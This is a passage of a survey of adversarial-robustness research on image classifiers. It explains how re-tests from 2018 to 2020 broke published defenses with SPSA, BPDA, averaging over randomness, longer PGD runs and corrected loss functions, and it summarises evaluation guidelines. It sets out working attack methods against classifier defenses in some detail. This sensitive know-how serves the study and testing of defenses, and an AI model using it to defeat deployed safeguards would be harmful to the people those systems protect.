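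1. Draw n random patterns v₁, …, vₙ, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel value.
2. For each pattern, run the whole defended model on x + δvᵢ and on x − δvᵢ, where δ is a small fixed number, and compute J for both.
3. Divide the difference between the two values of J by 2δ, and multiply the result by the pattern vᵢ.
4. Average over all n patterns to get the estimated gradient.
5. Move the image a short way in the direction that lowers J, and project it back into the permitted region.

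The estimate in step 4 is

g = (1/n) · Σ [ J(x + δvᵢ) − J(x − δvᵢ) ] / (2δ) · vᵢ

If an image has two pixels, and J rises by 3 per unit of the first and by 1 per unit of the second, the true gradient is (3, 1). The pattern (+1, +1) gives a slope of 4 and the estimate (4, 4). The pattern (+1, −1) gives a slope of 2 and the estimate (2, −2). The average of the two estimates is the true gradient.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values instead of two, so each pixel's estimate picks up noise from all the others and the attack needs many patterns. The main experiments used 8,192 patterns per step for up to 100 steps. Each pattern requires two evaluations of the model, so attacking a single image could take up to 1.6 million evaluations, although the attack often succeeded within ten steps.

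SPSA can work where the true gradient is zero, as with JPEG compression, because it changes every pixel by a finite amount, δ, which crosses some of the jumps in the output. It also does not have to backpropagate through a long cleaning procedure like PixelDefend's.

SPSA can still overstate robustness if it uses too few patterns per step. On an undefended ImageNet network whose true robust accuracy was 0% at the bound tested, accuracy under SPSA was 29% with 256 patterns per step, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192.

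### What the DeepMind team found

Uesato and colleagues compared each defense's accuracy under an attack like the one in its original evaluation with its accuracy under a stronger attack:

| Defense | Dataset | L∞ bound | Original type of attack | Stronger attack | Method of the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75% | about 10% | SPSA |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 47% | no lower | SPSA |
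| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | Gradients sampled over the random choices |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD |

Only PixelDefend and JPEG compression needed the gradient-free attack. The guided denoiser, a network that cleans each image before an ordinary classifier processes it, is the clearest failure in the table because it did not mask its gradients at all. Liao and colleagues trained it to make the classifier's logits for a cleaned image match those for the original, unperturbed image. It won a 2017 competition at the NIPS machine learning conference against more than 100 attacks whose designers did not know which defense they would face.

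For their white-box test, Liao and colleagues made adversarial examples on the classifier alone, then passed them through the denoiser and classifier together. Because the two form one differentiable network, Uesato and colleagues could run PGD on the combined network, and accuracy fell from 75% to 0%.

The 75% for PixelDefend is much higher than the 46% that the defense's designers had reported and that the ICLR study took as its starting point. Uesato and colleagues had rebuilt PixelDefend with a faster, gradient-based search for a more probable image, and they measured the 75% against transferred fast gradient sign examples alone. They could test only 100 images. They acknowledged that exact values might differ between implementations, so the drop of 65 points probably overstates how far the original paper's figure was wrong. The main results of the two studies are still close, with 9%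 accuracy under the ICLR attack and about 10% under SPSA.

PixelDefend's designers had also suggested using their probability model as a detector. With a threshold that rejected 1% of natural images, the detector caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD examples. Uesato and colleagues then added the model's probability score to the attack's objective. The new examples fooled the classifier and were more probable than the originals, and the detector caught none of them. The 2017 detectors had failed in the same way.

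Against adversarial training, SPSA alone was a slightly weaker attack than PGD, leaving 51% accuracy compared with 47%. It succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This is some evidence that the network had not learned to mask its gradients, though the researchers called it far from conclusive.

### Both white-box defenses at CVPR 2018

Two papers at the 2018 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) proposed white-box defenses. One presented the guided denoiser again. The other, by Prakash and colleagues, presented Pixel Deflection, which replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths away the resulting noise.

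Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the accuracy of both Pixel Deflection and the denoiser to 0% on ImageNet. They limited changes to 4/255, a tighter bound than either original paper had used. They used existing techniques, applying BPDA to the pixel replacement in Pixel Deflection and unmodified PGD to the denoiser. When they targeted a specific wrong label, the attack on the denoiser succeeded every time. The attack on Pixel Deflection succeeded for 97% of images, counting an image only if at least nine of ten random draws produced the target label. Both teams had released their code and trained models, so the results could not be blamed on a faulty reimplementation.

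Liao and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that their white-box attacks were really "oblivious attacks", meaning that the attacker doesn't know there is a defense. They took this category from a 2017 study of detectors by Carlini and Wagner, who called it the zero-knowledge attacker.

Athalye and Carlini replied that the category was meant only to show that some detectors failed even against an extremely weak attacker. Many published defenses already stopped such attackers. A serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place, and even a black-box attacker normally knows what kind of defense is in use and lacks only its exact parameters.

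This re-test is somewhat at odds with the principle that a re-test should respect the claims of a defense's designers. On a narrow reading of those claims, the denoiser worked as described against oblivious attackers. Athalye and Carlini refuted the "white-box" label and showed that the narrower claim was of little value.

### Adversarial logit pairing

At the time of the ICLR study, it was unclear whether adversarial training could work on a dataset as large as ImageNet. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow set out to answer that question and improve on adversarial training.

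Their reasoning was that adversarial training teaches a network to label both a photograph of a cat and its altered version as "cat", but gives no hint that the altered image is closer to that photograph than to any other cat. Adversarial logit pairing, or ALP, supplies the hint by adding a penalty to the training loss:

J + λ · (1/m) · Σ D( Z(xᵢ), Z(x̃ᵢ) )

J is the usual loss on a batch of m clean images and their m altered versions. Z(xᵢ) and Z(x̃ᵢ) are the logits for a clean image and its altered version, D measures the distance between them, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If a two-class network gives a clean image the logits (5, 1) and the altered one (3, 2), it labels both correctly, but the squared distance between the logits is 4 + 1 = 5, so training continues to push the logits together.

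Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted white-box attacks with a bound of 16/255. The best earlier defense had reached 1.5%, and their adversarially trained network without the penalty reached 3.9%. They tried eight kinds of attack and reported the worst result for each network, but none of the attacks took more than ten steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. They first used the evaluation program that came with the network, and raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network give the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

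Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random one. Around some images, the surface for the ALP network was bumpier than for an ordinary network and had a dip close to the original image. An attack that starts in such a dip needs more steps to climb out. When they followed PGD on single images, it took longer on the ALP network and needed more than ten steps, but it still succeeded.

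Two features of the training may have contributed. ALP minimizes the loss on clean images as well as altered ones, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images. It also trains on targeted examples, which push the network toward one particular wrong label and so may be less damaging than the worst permitted change. Kannan and colleagues had followed the ICLR study's advice to use targeted attacks on ImageNet, but that advice was about demonstrating attacks, not training or evaluating defenses.

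### The reply, and what was left of the method

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result privately, but said that the figures in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released and were now investigating. This reservation is fair because, according to the code repository *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the attack used ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and the 27.9% came from a different type of network. The 0.6% therefore shows that the released model was not robust, but not how a better-trained model would have done.

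Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined the method more broadly in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They pointed out that the network in the earlier test had been trained with the penalty but without the loss on adversarial examples, while Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended using both. Mosbach and colleagues also tested two variants from the original paper that need less computation because they use no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing pulls together the logits of two unrelated clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits.

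For MNIST, at the usual bound of 0.3, they trained their own networks and measured accuracy on 1,000 images:

| Training method | PGD, default settings | SPSA | PGD, strongest settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.9% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% | 95.7% | 85.7% |

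The default attack took 40 small steps from one random starting point. The strongest attack took 200 steps, each about two-thirds as large as the perturbation bound, from each of 10,000 starting points, which required two million gradient calculations per image. For some images, only a few starts led to an adversarial example, and the rest ended at local peaks of the loss where the model still classified the image correctly. Large steps and repeated starts helped because the loss had so many of these peaks.

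SPSA, a gradient-free attack, also got stuck on distorted loss surfaces. A tester who ran it once as a check would still have credited logit squeezing with 54% accuracy, so running a gradient-free attack does not rule out a distorted loss surface.

ALP performed better than its variants that need less computation. Adding it to networks trained on an even mix of clean and adversarial images raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.2% to 89.9% on MNIST and from 9.4% to 13.5% on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. With purely adversarial training, it made little difference on Tiny ImageNet (16.3% and 16.5%) and slightly lowered accuracy on MNIST. The accuracy of a Tiny ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains came from real robustness or from more distortion of the loss.

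The paper's low baseline was also misleading. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, December 2018) trained an ImageNet network on adversarial images only. Without any extra defense, the network had 49.7% accuracy under the ten-step attack at 16/255, where Kannan and colleagues had measured 3.9% for their version of adversarial training. A larger network with added filtering layers still had 42.6% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack. Adversarial training did work on ImageNet, but it required running 128 graphics processors for one to two days.

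Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, traced much of the difference to the clean images in the training data. They trained every version in the same way and attacked each with 2,000 steps of PGD. A network trained on both clean and adversarial images kept 20.9% accuracy, or 23.0% with ALP added, while one trained on adversarial images alone kept 39.2%.

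Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalization, a standard component that rescales a layer's values using their average and spread across a batch of images. Clean and adversarial images have different averages and spreads, so one set of statistics suits neither. With separate statistics for each kind, the mixed network reached 38.3% without ALP and 35.3% with it. The pairing penalty had slightly improved a poor training set-up, but it brought no benefit once the set-up was repaired. Xie and Yuille's 23.0% shows that the method did not have to fail almost completely, as the released model did. They attributed the gap between the two results mainly to training settings.

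### Why evaluate a defense at all

In February 2019, Carlini and eight colleagues published guidelines for testing defenses, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Members of the group had carried out many of the re-tests, and several had also proposed defenses. The group included Goodfellow and Kurakin, two of the three researchers who had proposed ALP. The guidelines list the ALP re-test among those that had exposed faulty or incomplete evaluations.

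The guidelines begin with three reasons for wanting a robust model, because the reason determines what a good test is:

- Someone may attack the system. People have an incentive to get spam past a filter or advertisements past an ad blocker. Here the threat model should describe a real attacker, who may have no access to the model.
- A designer may want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, whether or not anyone attacks it. An attacker's search can expose rare failures in, say, a self-driving car's vision that random testing would miss.
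- Robustness measures progress toward human abilities. Models match people on many benchmarks, yet a small change can reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing.

All three need an estimate of how badly the model could fail at worst. The guidelines therefore assume that the tester will switch from defending the model to trying as hard as possible to break it, and will spend whatever time it takes to find the best attack.

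### The tests and the failures they would have caught

The guidelines mainly require an adaptive attack on the complete defense. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with standard attacks at default settings to be of very limited use, and they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Those of them who introduced this "zero-knowledge" attacker in 2017 regret not having made its purpose explicit.

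The rest is a checklist, which takes in the warning signs of masked gradients from the ICLR study. Its authors included each item because they knew of several evaluations whose flaws it would have revealed. They mostly do not say which, but the defenses of the preceding years supply examples:

| Test | A failure it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defense, end to end | The guided denoiser, tested only with examples made on the bare classifier |
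| Don't rely on the attack used in training | Thermometer encoding, about 80% under its own attack and 30% under BPDA |
| Try an attack that needs no gradients | PixelDefend, reduced to about 10% by SPSA |
| Try a transfer attack from a similar model | Defensive distillation, fooled by examples made on an ordinary network |
| Average over the defense's random choices | Random resizing and padding, reduced to 0% |
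| Replace steps that have no slope | JPEG compression and Pixel Deflection, both reduced to 0% |
| Double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls | Adversarial logit pairing, tested with at most ten |
| Vary the step size and the starting point | Logit squeezing, reduced from 70.6% to 5.0% |
| Check that an unlimited attack always succeeds | Defense-GAN, whose strongest version an unlimited attack fooled less than 5% of the time |

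Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks with a bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though in some cases researchers had needed a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a small limit on steps does not count as part of the threat model.

Some levels of robustness are impossible for any defense. With an L∞ bound of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so no model can do better than guessing. A typical MNIST digit is within an L2 distance of 9 of some image with a different label. A claim of robustness beyond such limits suggests that the attack used to test the defense is broken.

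Other items test the attack program itself. If a defense makes random choices, the tester should fix them to one value and confirm that the attack succeeds, then restore the randomness gradually. A new attack should first break a model known to be weak. The low-compute SPSA runs that left an undefended network with 29% accuracy would have failed this check.

The guidelines also change how to combine results from several attacks. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another on images 41 to 80. An attacker can try both on every image and keep whichever works, so the correct accuracy is 20%, not the 50% measured with the better attack alone.

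Designers should release their code and the exact trained model they tested. In the ICLR study, the three researchers spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues warned against judging a defense by whether it satisfies every item on the list. A useless defense could satisfy them all, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not. Gradient-free attacks, one of the main checks for masked gradients, worked badly on randomized models. The list covers only mistakes that were common in early 2019, and they expected designers to make different ones later. They estimated that only one paper re-tested earlier defenses for every ten that proposed a defense, and they thought re-tests would remain worthwhile even if every designer followed the guidelines.

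## Thirteen defenses re-tested in 2020: attacks that failed to optimize

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no researchers who proposed a defense in 2017 tested it with an adaptive attack, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defenses to find out whether the better testing had produced better defenses. Stronger attacks broke all thirteen, lowering each one's accuracy well below what its designers had reported.

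According to the study, three of the thirteen original papers contained no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks, so "nearly all" overstates how many of them did.

### How the study worked

The team consisted of Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry. They considered only defenses accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, because independent reviewers had found that work interesting and sound. Each defense also had to illustrate a distinct idea, so if two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the team took only one.

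The team reported on every defense it initially selected, so it did not pick the thirteen for having failed. But they were not a random sample, so the fact that all of them failed does not establish the failure rate for all defenses of the period.

Earlier re-tests had mostly presented only the final, successful attack. Many papers reused an attack that had broken a previous defense without adapting it to the new one, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the earlier re-tests had encouraged this. The 2020 study therefore records, for each defense, what looked suspicious on a first reading of the paper and code, which experiments followed, which attacks failed, and what finally worked. Readers can see which weaknesses the team predicted and which it found by accident.

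The study also argues that the problem was method, not missing tools. The 2018 re-tests needed new techniques such as BPDA, but in 2020 the team built its own attacks from tools that were already well known. The argument is slightly unfair to one group of designers, because one tool used against their defense appeared only after their paper, though that tool accounted for just the last few percentage points.

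The evidence is also stronger than in earlier re-tests because every defense's designers had released their code or supplied it on request. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied to the attackers and confirmed the results.

For eight of the thirteen, the original attack aimed at roughly the right goal but searched for it badly. (The other five all include a way of rejecting suspicious inputs, and their original attacks mostly pursued the wrong goal.) Seven of the eight have results on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ bound of about 8/255 unless the table gives another:

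| Defense | Idea | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy in the 2020 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Make the output jump at tiny changes | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Give the classes widely separated codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Pull each class toward its own fixed point | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Train networks to disagree about wrong labels | 48% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
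| EMPIR | Let networks of different numerical precision vote | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
| Mixup Inference | Blend the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Delete random pixels and fill the gaps | 50% | 32% |

The eighth defense, a sparse Fourier transform, limits how many pixels an attacker can change, so its results are not comparable.

### A loss surface full of jumps

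Attackers had overcome the ICLR 2018 defenses by approximating their hidden gradients. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) knew this and proposed destroying the gradients instead, in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*.

Most networks apply a simple function called ReLU to the output of each layer, which sets negative values to zero. k-Winners-Take-All, or k-WTA, keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

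φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest elements of y, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a layer produces the values 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.2, and k is 2. The next layer receives 5.0, 3.1, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image swaps the two middle values, the next layer receives 5.0, 0, 3.1 and 0. If that layer multiplies the second value by +1 and the third by −1, their contribution to its sum jumps from 3.1 to −3.1. This jump can change which values later layers keep, causing further jumps there.

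A smaller k produces larger jumps, because the values that swap at the cutoff are larger. In the strongest version, k was a tenth of the layer's size. Xiao and colleagues also proved that, in a wide enough layer with random starting weights, even small changes to the input almost always alter the set of winners. They still found such networks easy to train. A small change to the weights affects the winners for only a few training images at a time, so the average loss stays fairly smooth.

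On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained k-WTA network kept about 50% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 43.6% for the same network with ReLU. They knew of no smooth stand-in that would allow a BPDA attack. They argued that even if one existed, the attacker would need it in every layer, and the errors would quickly build up.

They also checked whether black-box attacks did better than white-box ones, a known sign of masked gradients. For what they called the strongest black-box attack, they made adversarial examples on an independently trained copy of the network. The network kept 67.2% accuracy against these examples, so the white-box attack was stronger, as expected if gradients are not masked.

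But this check could hardly have exposed a problem, because a transfer attack needs a copy that behaves much like the target, and k-WTA networks with the same design did not behave alike. Without adversarial training, examples made on one ordinary ReLU network reduced another's accuracy to 4.8%, while examples made on one k-WTA network reduced another's only to 71.2%. Tramèr and colleagues add that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

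The team began with standard PGD, using 400 steps where the original test had used 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. A plot of the loss near a test image showed why. Along a random direction, the loss repeatedly stayed roughly constant and then jumped to another level, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau but no information about the jumps on either side.

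A staircase has the same property. The slope is zero on every step, so someone has to compare the heights of two points several steps apart to learn which way the staircase rises.

The final attack therefore estimated the average slope over a much wider region. At each step, it sampled 20,000 random perturbations with a typical size of 8/255, the full attack bound. Over 100 steps, it used two million samples per image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary k-WTA network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

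The study describes this as a black-box attack that estimates gradients from differences in the loss, but its formula averages the network's own gradients. The two methods give different results on a staircase-shaped loss, where the network's gradients are zero on every step and so average to zero. Anyone repeating the attack needs to know which method the team used.

Adversarial training lost almost all its benefit with k-WTA, probably for the same reason as with thermometer encoding. The designers had trained against an eight-step PGD attack, which must have missed many adversarial examples if even 400 steps found them only by chance.

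### Unstable logarithms

A standard classifier's ideal output for each class is a single 1 among zeros, so the ideal outputs for any two classes differ in only two places. Verma and Swami, in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, gave each class a longer code instead. They borrowed the idea from communications engineering, where codes that differ in many places let a receiver recover a message even if noise has corrupted some of it. In their 32-digit code, any two classes differ in 16 places.

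Four separate networks each produce a quarter of the digits, so that an error in one network is less likely to come with errors in the others. The function tanh then squeezes each output z into the range from −1 to 1. The defense compares the result with the code Cₖ for each class k:

p(k) = max( tanh(z) · Cₖ , 0 ) / Σᵢ max( tanh(z) · Cᵢ , 0 )

For example, suppose four classes have the codes (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). If the squeezed outputs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and −0.2, their scores against the four codes are 2.4, 1.2, 1.0 and −1.0. The defense replaces the negative score with zero and gives the first class a probability of 2.4/4.6, or 52%. It still picks the first class even though the last output has the wrong sign.

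Verma and Swami reported 57.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD for the 32-digit version, compared with 47.0% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Verma and Swami's networks had no adversarial training. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2019, and the summary review called the results "very promising".

The paper also plots accuracy against the size of the permitted change. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that accuracy was still close to 40% at an L∞ bound of 0.5. At that bound, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can correctly label more than roughly 10% of the images in a balanced ten-class test. The attack therefore failed to find adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images.

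Verma and Swami mention the grey square to explain why accuracy drops sharply around that point. But because accuracy fell to nearly zero at still larger bounds, they called the curve "crucial evidence" of real robustness and wrote that the defense did not rely on masked gradients. They had run one of the recommended tests, checking that attacks succeed more often at a larger bound, but had not compared the accuracy on the curve with the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach at the same bound.

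The team found a likely cause in the code. After tanh and the comparison with the codes, the program computed the loss by applying a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. The softmax cancels the first logarithm mathematically, but on a computer the calculation runs into numerical problems. For an input of 10, tanh is about 0.999999996, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to 1, and the slope computed from that value is exactly zero. The logarithm has the opposite problem near zero, where its slope becomes enormous.

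Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the extra logarithm from the attack, and used the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, which compares scores directly. That alone brought accuracy below 20%. They then added three routine improvements:

- They ran a separate targeted attack for each of the nine wrong labels.
- They repeated each of these attacks from five random starting points.
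- They counted an image as broken if any of the 100 steps produced an adversarial example, not just the last.

Together these brought accuracy below 5%. The steps total at most 4,500 per image, which is little computation compared with the two million samples used against k-WTA.

The Max-Mahalanobis loss, from Tianyu Pang and several co-authors, failed for a related reason. It trains a network to turn each image into a list of numbers g(x) that lies close to a fixed center μ for the image's class. The classifier then picks the class with the nearest center:

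f(x) = the class i with the smallest ‖g(x) − μᵢ‖

The original tests treated the negative distances as logits and ran standard attacks on the softmax probabilities. The highest logit was usually near 0 and the others were near −200. The softmax turns a gap of 200 into a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Defensive distillation had saturated the softmax in the same way in 2015.

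Dividing the logits by a constant, which had worked against distillation, lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The team then dropped the softmax and minimized the distance ‖g(x′) − μᵢ‖² to each wrong center in turn, and accuracy fell below 0.5%. The attackers needed only the rule by which the trained classifier picks a label, not the original paper's extensive theory about where to put the centers.

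### Too few steps

Some of the same researchers had earlier proposed a defense with neither jumps nor unstable arithmetic. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained several networks together and averaged their predictions. They wanted the networks to differ because adversarial examples tend to transfer between similar networks. Disagreement about the correct label would make the ensemble less accurate, so they made the networks differ only in their predictions for the wrong labels.

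For each training image, the method removes the correct class from every network's list of probabilities and scales what remains to length 1. It measures diversity as the squared volume that these lists span when treated as arrows in space. For two networks with lists u and v, this is

diversity = 1 − (u · v)²

Suppose two networks correctly recognize a cat and the only wrong labels are dog and frog. If their scaled lists are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the diversity is 1 − 0.96², or about 0.08. If one network puts all its remaining probability on dog and the other puts all of it on frog, the diversity is 1. An attacker who pushes the image toward dog should then fool the first network more easily than the second.

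Training also rewards the ensemble for spreading its probability over the classes. Pang and colleagues proved that this second reward is necessary. Without it, the best solution is for every network to give the correct class a probability of 1, which leaves none for the other classes and makes the networks' predictions identical.

This method should not hide gradients, so Tramèr and colleagues expected ordinary attacks to work if run properly. They found two odd results in the original tests. At a bound of 0.02, the ensemble had an accuracy of 30.4%, compared with 27.8% for a leading adversarially trained model. PGD was also often a weaker attack than the basic iterative method, which differs only in starting from the original image instead of a random point nearby.

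Both attacks had taken ten steps, each a tenth of the bound. A pixel value that starts unchanged can reach the edge of the permitted range only if all ten steps go in the same direction, so the attack cannot make up for a wrong step. A value that starts at the wrong edge can get no further than its original value. This may explain why the random start made PGD worse.

The team took the trained networks that the designers had released and changed one setting after another, at a bound of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit:

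| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original PGD attack, 10 steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs for each image | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| A few repeats of that attack | 0% |

Tripling the step size cut the reported accuracy by almost half without adding computation. Running PGD for more than 250 steps did not lower accuracy further, which indicated that it had converged.

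For the last few images, the team used the Brendel and Bethge attack, which appeared after the ensemble paper. While PGD starts close to the original image and searches for a wrong label, this attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels toward the original.

The original paper used seven attacks, but three were close variants of PGD with the same ten steps, so if one failed, the others were likely to fail too. Two more, including C&W, used 1,000 steps. The re-testing team considered even that low, because those attacks use much of their computation to adjust an internal constant.

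EMPIR combines three networks by majority vote. One stores its numbers at full precision, and the other two round theirs to two or four bits. Sen and colleagues, who proposed it, tested it with 40 steps of PGD and measured 13.5% accuracy at a bound of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities, ran 100 steps on the average, and measured 1.5% accuracy at a bound of 0.031, so the true accuracy at 0.1 can be no higher than 1.5%.

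The team had expected to need a better attack than one on the average of the three networks' probabilities, because the defense takes a vote. If the networks give a wrong label probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.57 and the attack appears to have succeeded, but the second and third networks may still outvote the first by choosing the correct label. The simple attack worked anyway, so the team did not pursue a better one.

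Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defenses, including k-WTA, error-correcting codes and ensemble diversity, against attackers who could not see the trained weights. In the adaptive version, the attacker asks the defended model to label some training images, trains a substitute on those labels, and attacks the substitute. Even against these less informed attackers, seven of the nine defenses improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

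### Leaving the defense out of the attack

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, considered an attacker who may change only a limited number of pixels but can change each of them completely, as a sticker on a road sign does. Their defense relies on the fact that a few wave patterns can describe most of a natural image, which is also why JPEG files are small. A handful of corrupted pixels does not fit such a description. The defense separates the two by repeating a pair of steps:

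1. Subtract the current estimate of the corruption from the input, convert the result to wave patterns, and keep the k strongest.
2. Subtract the picture that these patterns form from the input, and keep the t largest differences as the new estimate of the corruption.

A network trained on images compressed in this way then classifies the cleaned picture. In one test, an attack that changed 30 pixels lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 24.8%, and the correction raised it to 83.1%.

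Bafna and colleagues also proved that the recovered picture lies close to a compressed version of the original, whatever method the attacker uses. They acknowledged that there could still be an adversarial example within the proven distance, but thought it unclear how an attacker could find one, "as our defense is non-differentiable". In their experiments, they attacked only the classifier and then applied the correction to the resulting images.

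Tramèr and colleagues disagreed about the gradients, because keeping the largest values passes them on unchanged, with a slope of 1, and every other step is ordinary arithmetic. They only had to write the procedure in software that computes gradients automatically. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on the correction and the classifier together, with no other changes. The attack needed to alter a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with a published figure of 15 for an undefended network, so the defense made no measurable difference.

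The claimed robustness was implausible from the start. The paper reports more than 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 altered pixels, but other researchers had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit.

Like k-WTA, the correction keeps the largest values and discards the rest. That operation made the gradients useless in k-WTA, but an ordinary gradient attack succeeded here. Whether a step blocks an attack depends partly on the rest of the system, so a tester has to try the attack.

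### Randomness without averaging

Mixup Inference, also from Pang and co-authors, blends each input with other images before classifying it. In the version that the team tested, the defense picks 15 random images with a different predicted label, mixes each with the input, and averages the resulting logits:

ẑ(x) = (1/15) · Σ z( 0.6x + 0.4sₖ )

The blending shrinks an attacker's change to 60% of its size. The designers also hoped that a change tuned to one image would lose its effect once the blend was far from that image.

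They added the defense to an adversarially trained network that had 42.5% accuracy under attack. With the defense, they reported 63.4% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about it and about 57% against one who did. The team took the small difference as a warning, because knowing about a defense should normally help an attacker much more.

The paper describes the adaptive attack in two different ways. The code showed that the designers had run PGD several times and averaged the finished adversarial examples. If every run follows a poor gradient, the average is unlikely to be much better. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack and averaged the gradient over new random blends at every step. After 50 steps, accuracy was 43.9%, about the same as for the network without the defense. They did not try more steps or restarts, because the blending made the attack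 slow.

ME-Net, from Yang and colleagues, deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random and estimates the missing values from the rest. It resembles two defenses broken in 2018, the input transformations of Guo and colleagues and Pixel Deflection. But its designers had tested it much more carefully, using BPDA, several restarts, gradient-free attacks, and two adaptive attacks of their own. The study re-tested it partly to find out why such a thorough evaluation had missed something.

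The designers had restarted their attack several times but not averaged the gradient over the random deletions at each step, so every restart still followed unreliable gradients. Their gradient-free attacks did not make up for this, because such attacks also work badly on randomized models.

The team first repeated the original attack on ME-Net and got the same results as the designers, 35% accuracy for the standard version and 50% with adversarial training. It then added EOT, averaging over 40 random deletions at each step, and accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The same type of network gets more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the designers had trained against the attack without averaging.

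The remaining 15% puzzled the attackers, who suspected a bug in their own program. They had used BPDA to treat the whole cleaning procedure as if it returned its input unchanged. They found that on CIFAR-10 the procedure hardly filled in the missing pixels and returned roughly the same damaged image it had received. They then tried an attack that accounted for the deleted pixels and used the approximation only for the filling-in step, but it did slightly worse.

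They then removed the cleaning procedure and attacked the classifier alone. They could not get its accuracy below 10%, although an ordinary network would have fallen to about zero. Its gradients also formed patterns that a person could interpret, which other researchers had seen in adversarially trained networks. This classifier had been trained only on damaged and reconstructed images, without adversarial training.

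ME-Net's designers seem to have been partly right. Training on damaged images made the network somewhat more robust, while the random deletions at test time mainly made the attack harder to run. The 10% is only an upper bound, and Tramèr and colleagues did not determine why this training helps or whether a stronger attack would remove the effect.

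## Thirteen defenses re-tested in 2020: attacks with the wrong objective

The other five of the thirteen defenses can reject suspicious inputs, so an attack has to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. Most of the designers had written an attack that tried to do both, but Tramèr and colleagues found that several of these attacks searched for the wrong kind of image.

### Consistent loss functions

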